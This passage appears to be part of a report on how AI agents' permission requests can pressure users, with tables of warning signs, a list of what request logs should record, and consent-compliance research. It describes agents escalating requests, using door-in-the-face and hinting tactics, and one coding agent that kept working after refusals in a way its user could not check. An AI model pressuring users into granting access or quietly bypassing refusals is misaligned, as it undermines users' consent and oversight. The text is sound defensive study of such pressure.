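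| The user sees a reminder a month later | They keep the permission and know what it covers | They drop it or are surprised by it |
| The developer asks for a general preference again | It has changed along with their decisions | They still say they would rather not share |

In the second test, most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command, and it is hard to see how good experience could justify their approval.

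Changed preferences are weaker evidence of pressure, because someone can have a general preference and still have a good reason to make an exception. In the study of standing rules, about a quarter of the time, people whom the agent asked about every action departed from preferences they had stated a few minutes earlier, even though the requests did not escalate.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a user agreed out of trust or under pressure. If self-perception theory is right, people who grant a small request may then sincerely want to share more. They would keep the permission, feel no regret and give a sensible reason for it. Someone may also give in to pressure to share their calendar, find the feature useful and then share their mailbox out of trust. The developer can measure how much the sequence of requests increased sharing across a group without knowing which users it swayed. When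 the cause is unclear, the best guide to setting the limit seems to be how much harm a mistake could do. The limit can be looser for a permission that users can easily take back than for one that exposes their bank statements.

### What a request log should record

To look for pressure, a reviewer needs more detail than the short record that the combined rule requires:

1. the time, the agent that asked, and the exact words or screen;
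2. what a yes would allow, on what terms, and what the user had allowed at the start;
3. any earlier request that this one repeats, reduces or extends;
4. the answer, including "not now", a closed prompt or silence, and how long the request was on screen;
5. any remark about a missing permission, and any offer from the user that followed;
6. what the assistant did next, especially after a refusal;
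7. whether the user later used, changed or withdrew the permission;
8. the version of the assistant and, during a trial, the user's group.

A reviewer needs to see the assistant's later actions as well as its requests. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of a coding agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. A log of requests alone would show several refusals and no further requests, which looks like good behaviour.

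| Warning sign | Possible problem | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers get faster as approvals rise | Users have stopped reading | The requests are familiar and safe |
| Each request is slightly larger than the last one granted | An escalating sequence | The user's tasks are growing |
| A smaller request quickly follows a refusal | Door-in-the-face | The user asked for an alternative |
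| Terms often get worse after a yes | Low-balling | Prices really are changing |
| Users often offer access after the same remark | Hinting | The remark explains a real obstacle |
| Many permissions go unused | The assistant asks for more than it needs | Users need the feature only occasionally |

A reviewer can use these signs to decide where to look, but only a randomised comparison can show that a pattern of requests raised agreement. A log this detailed is sensitive, so a developer should collect it from people who have agreed to take part in a trial and delete it afterwards.

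In the practitioners' survey, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, but 42.1% said they sometimes skimp on reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Many users would probably skimp on reading a long log too, so the developer should assign someone to check it.

### Why hypothetical answers mislead

Experiments on consent suggest that people's answers could be badly wrong if they were only told about a sequence of requests and asked whether they would agree, though this would be easier than testing the sequence on them. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* reports that researchers asked 103 people to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search in another room, and all but three did. Most of the people who only imagined the request thought that a reasonable person would refuse.

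Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, found that the gap between predicted and actual compliance persisted in a more representative sample and when they paid people for accurate predictions. *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024) reports that about 95% of people agreed to a search, while those who only imagined the request predicted 44%. Even people who had just faced the request guessed only 67%.

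The researchers in these experiments asked face to face, so people may predict their reactions to software more accurately. But if they err in the same direction, a developer who relies on a survey will think users can easily refuse and set the limit too loosely. Adding a line such as "You can say no" may not solve the problem. In a second phone experiment, telling people that they could refuse did not significantly reduce the number who agreed.

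The people who design a request are not reliable judges either. OBHDP (2025), a newsletter from a journal on organisational behaviour, describes four studies in which people who asked for consent overestimated how informed the other person felt. Users can also misjudge themselves. About 70% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than 14% of Anthropic's testers refused the planted command. The two studies involved different people, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason for any trial to include a few requests that users ought to refuse.
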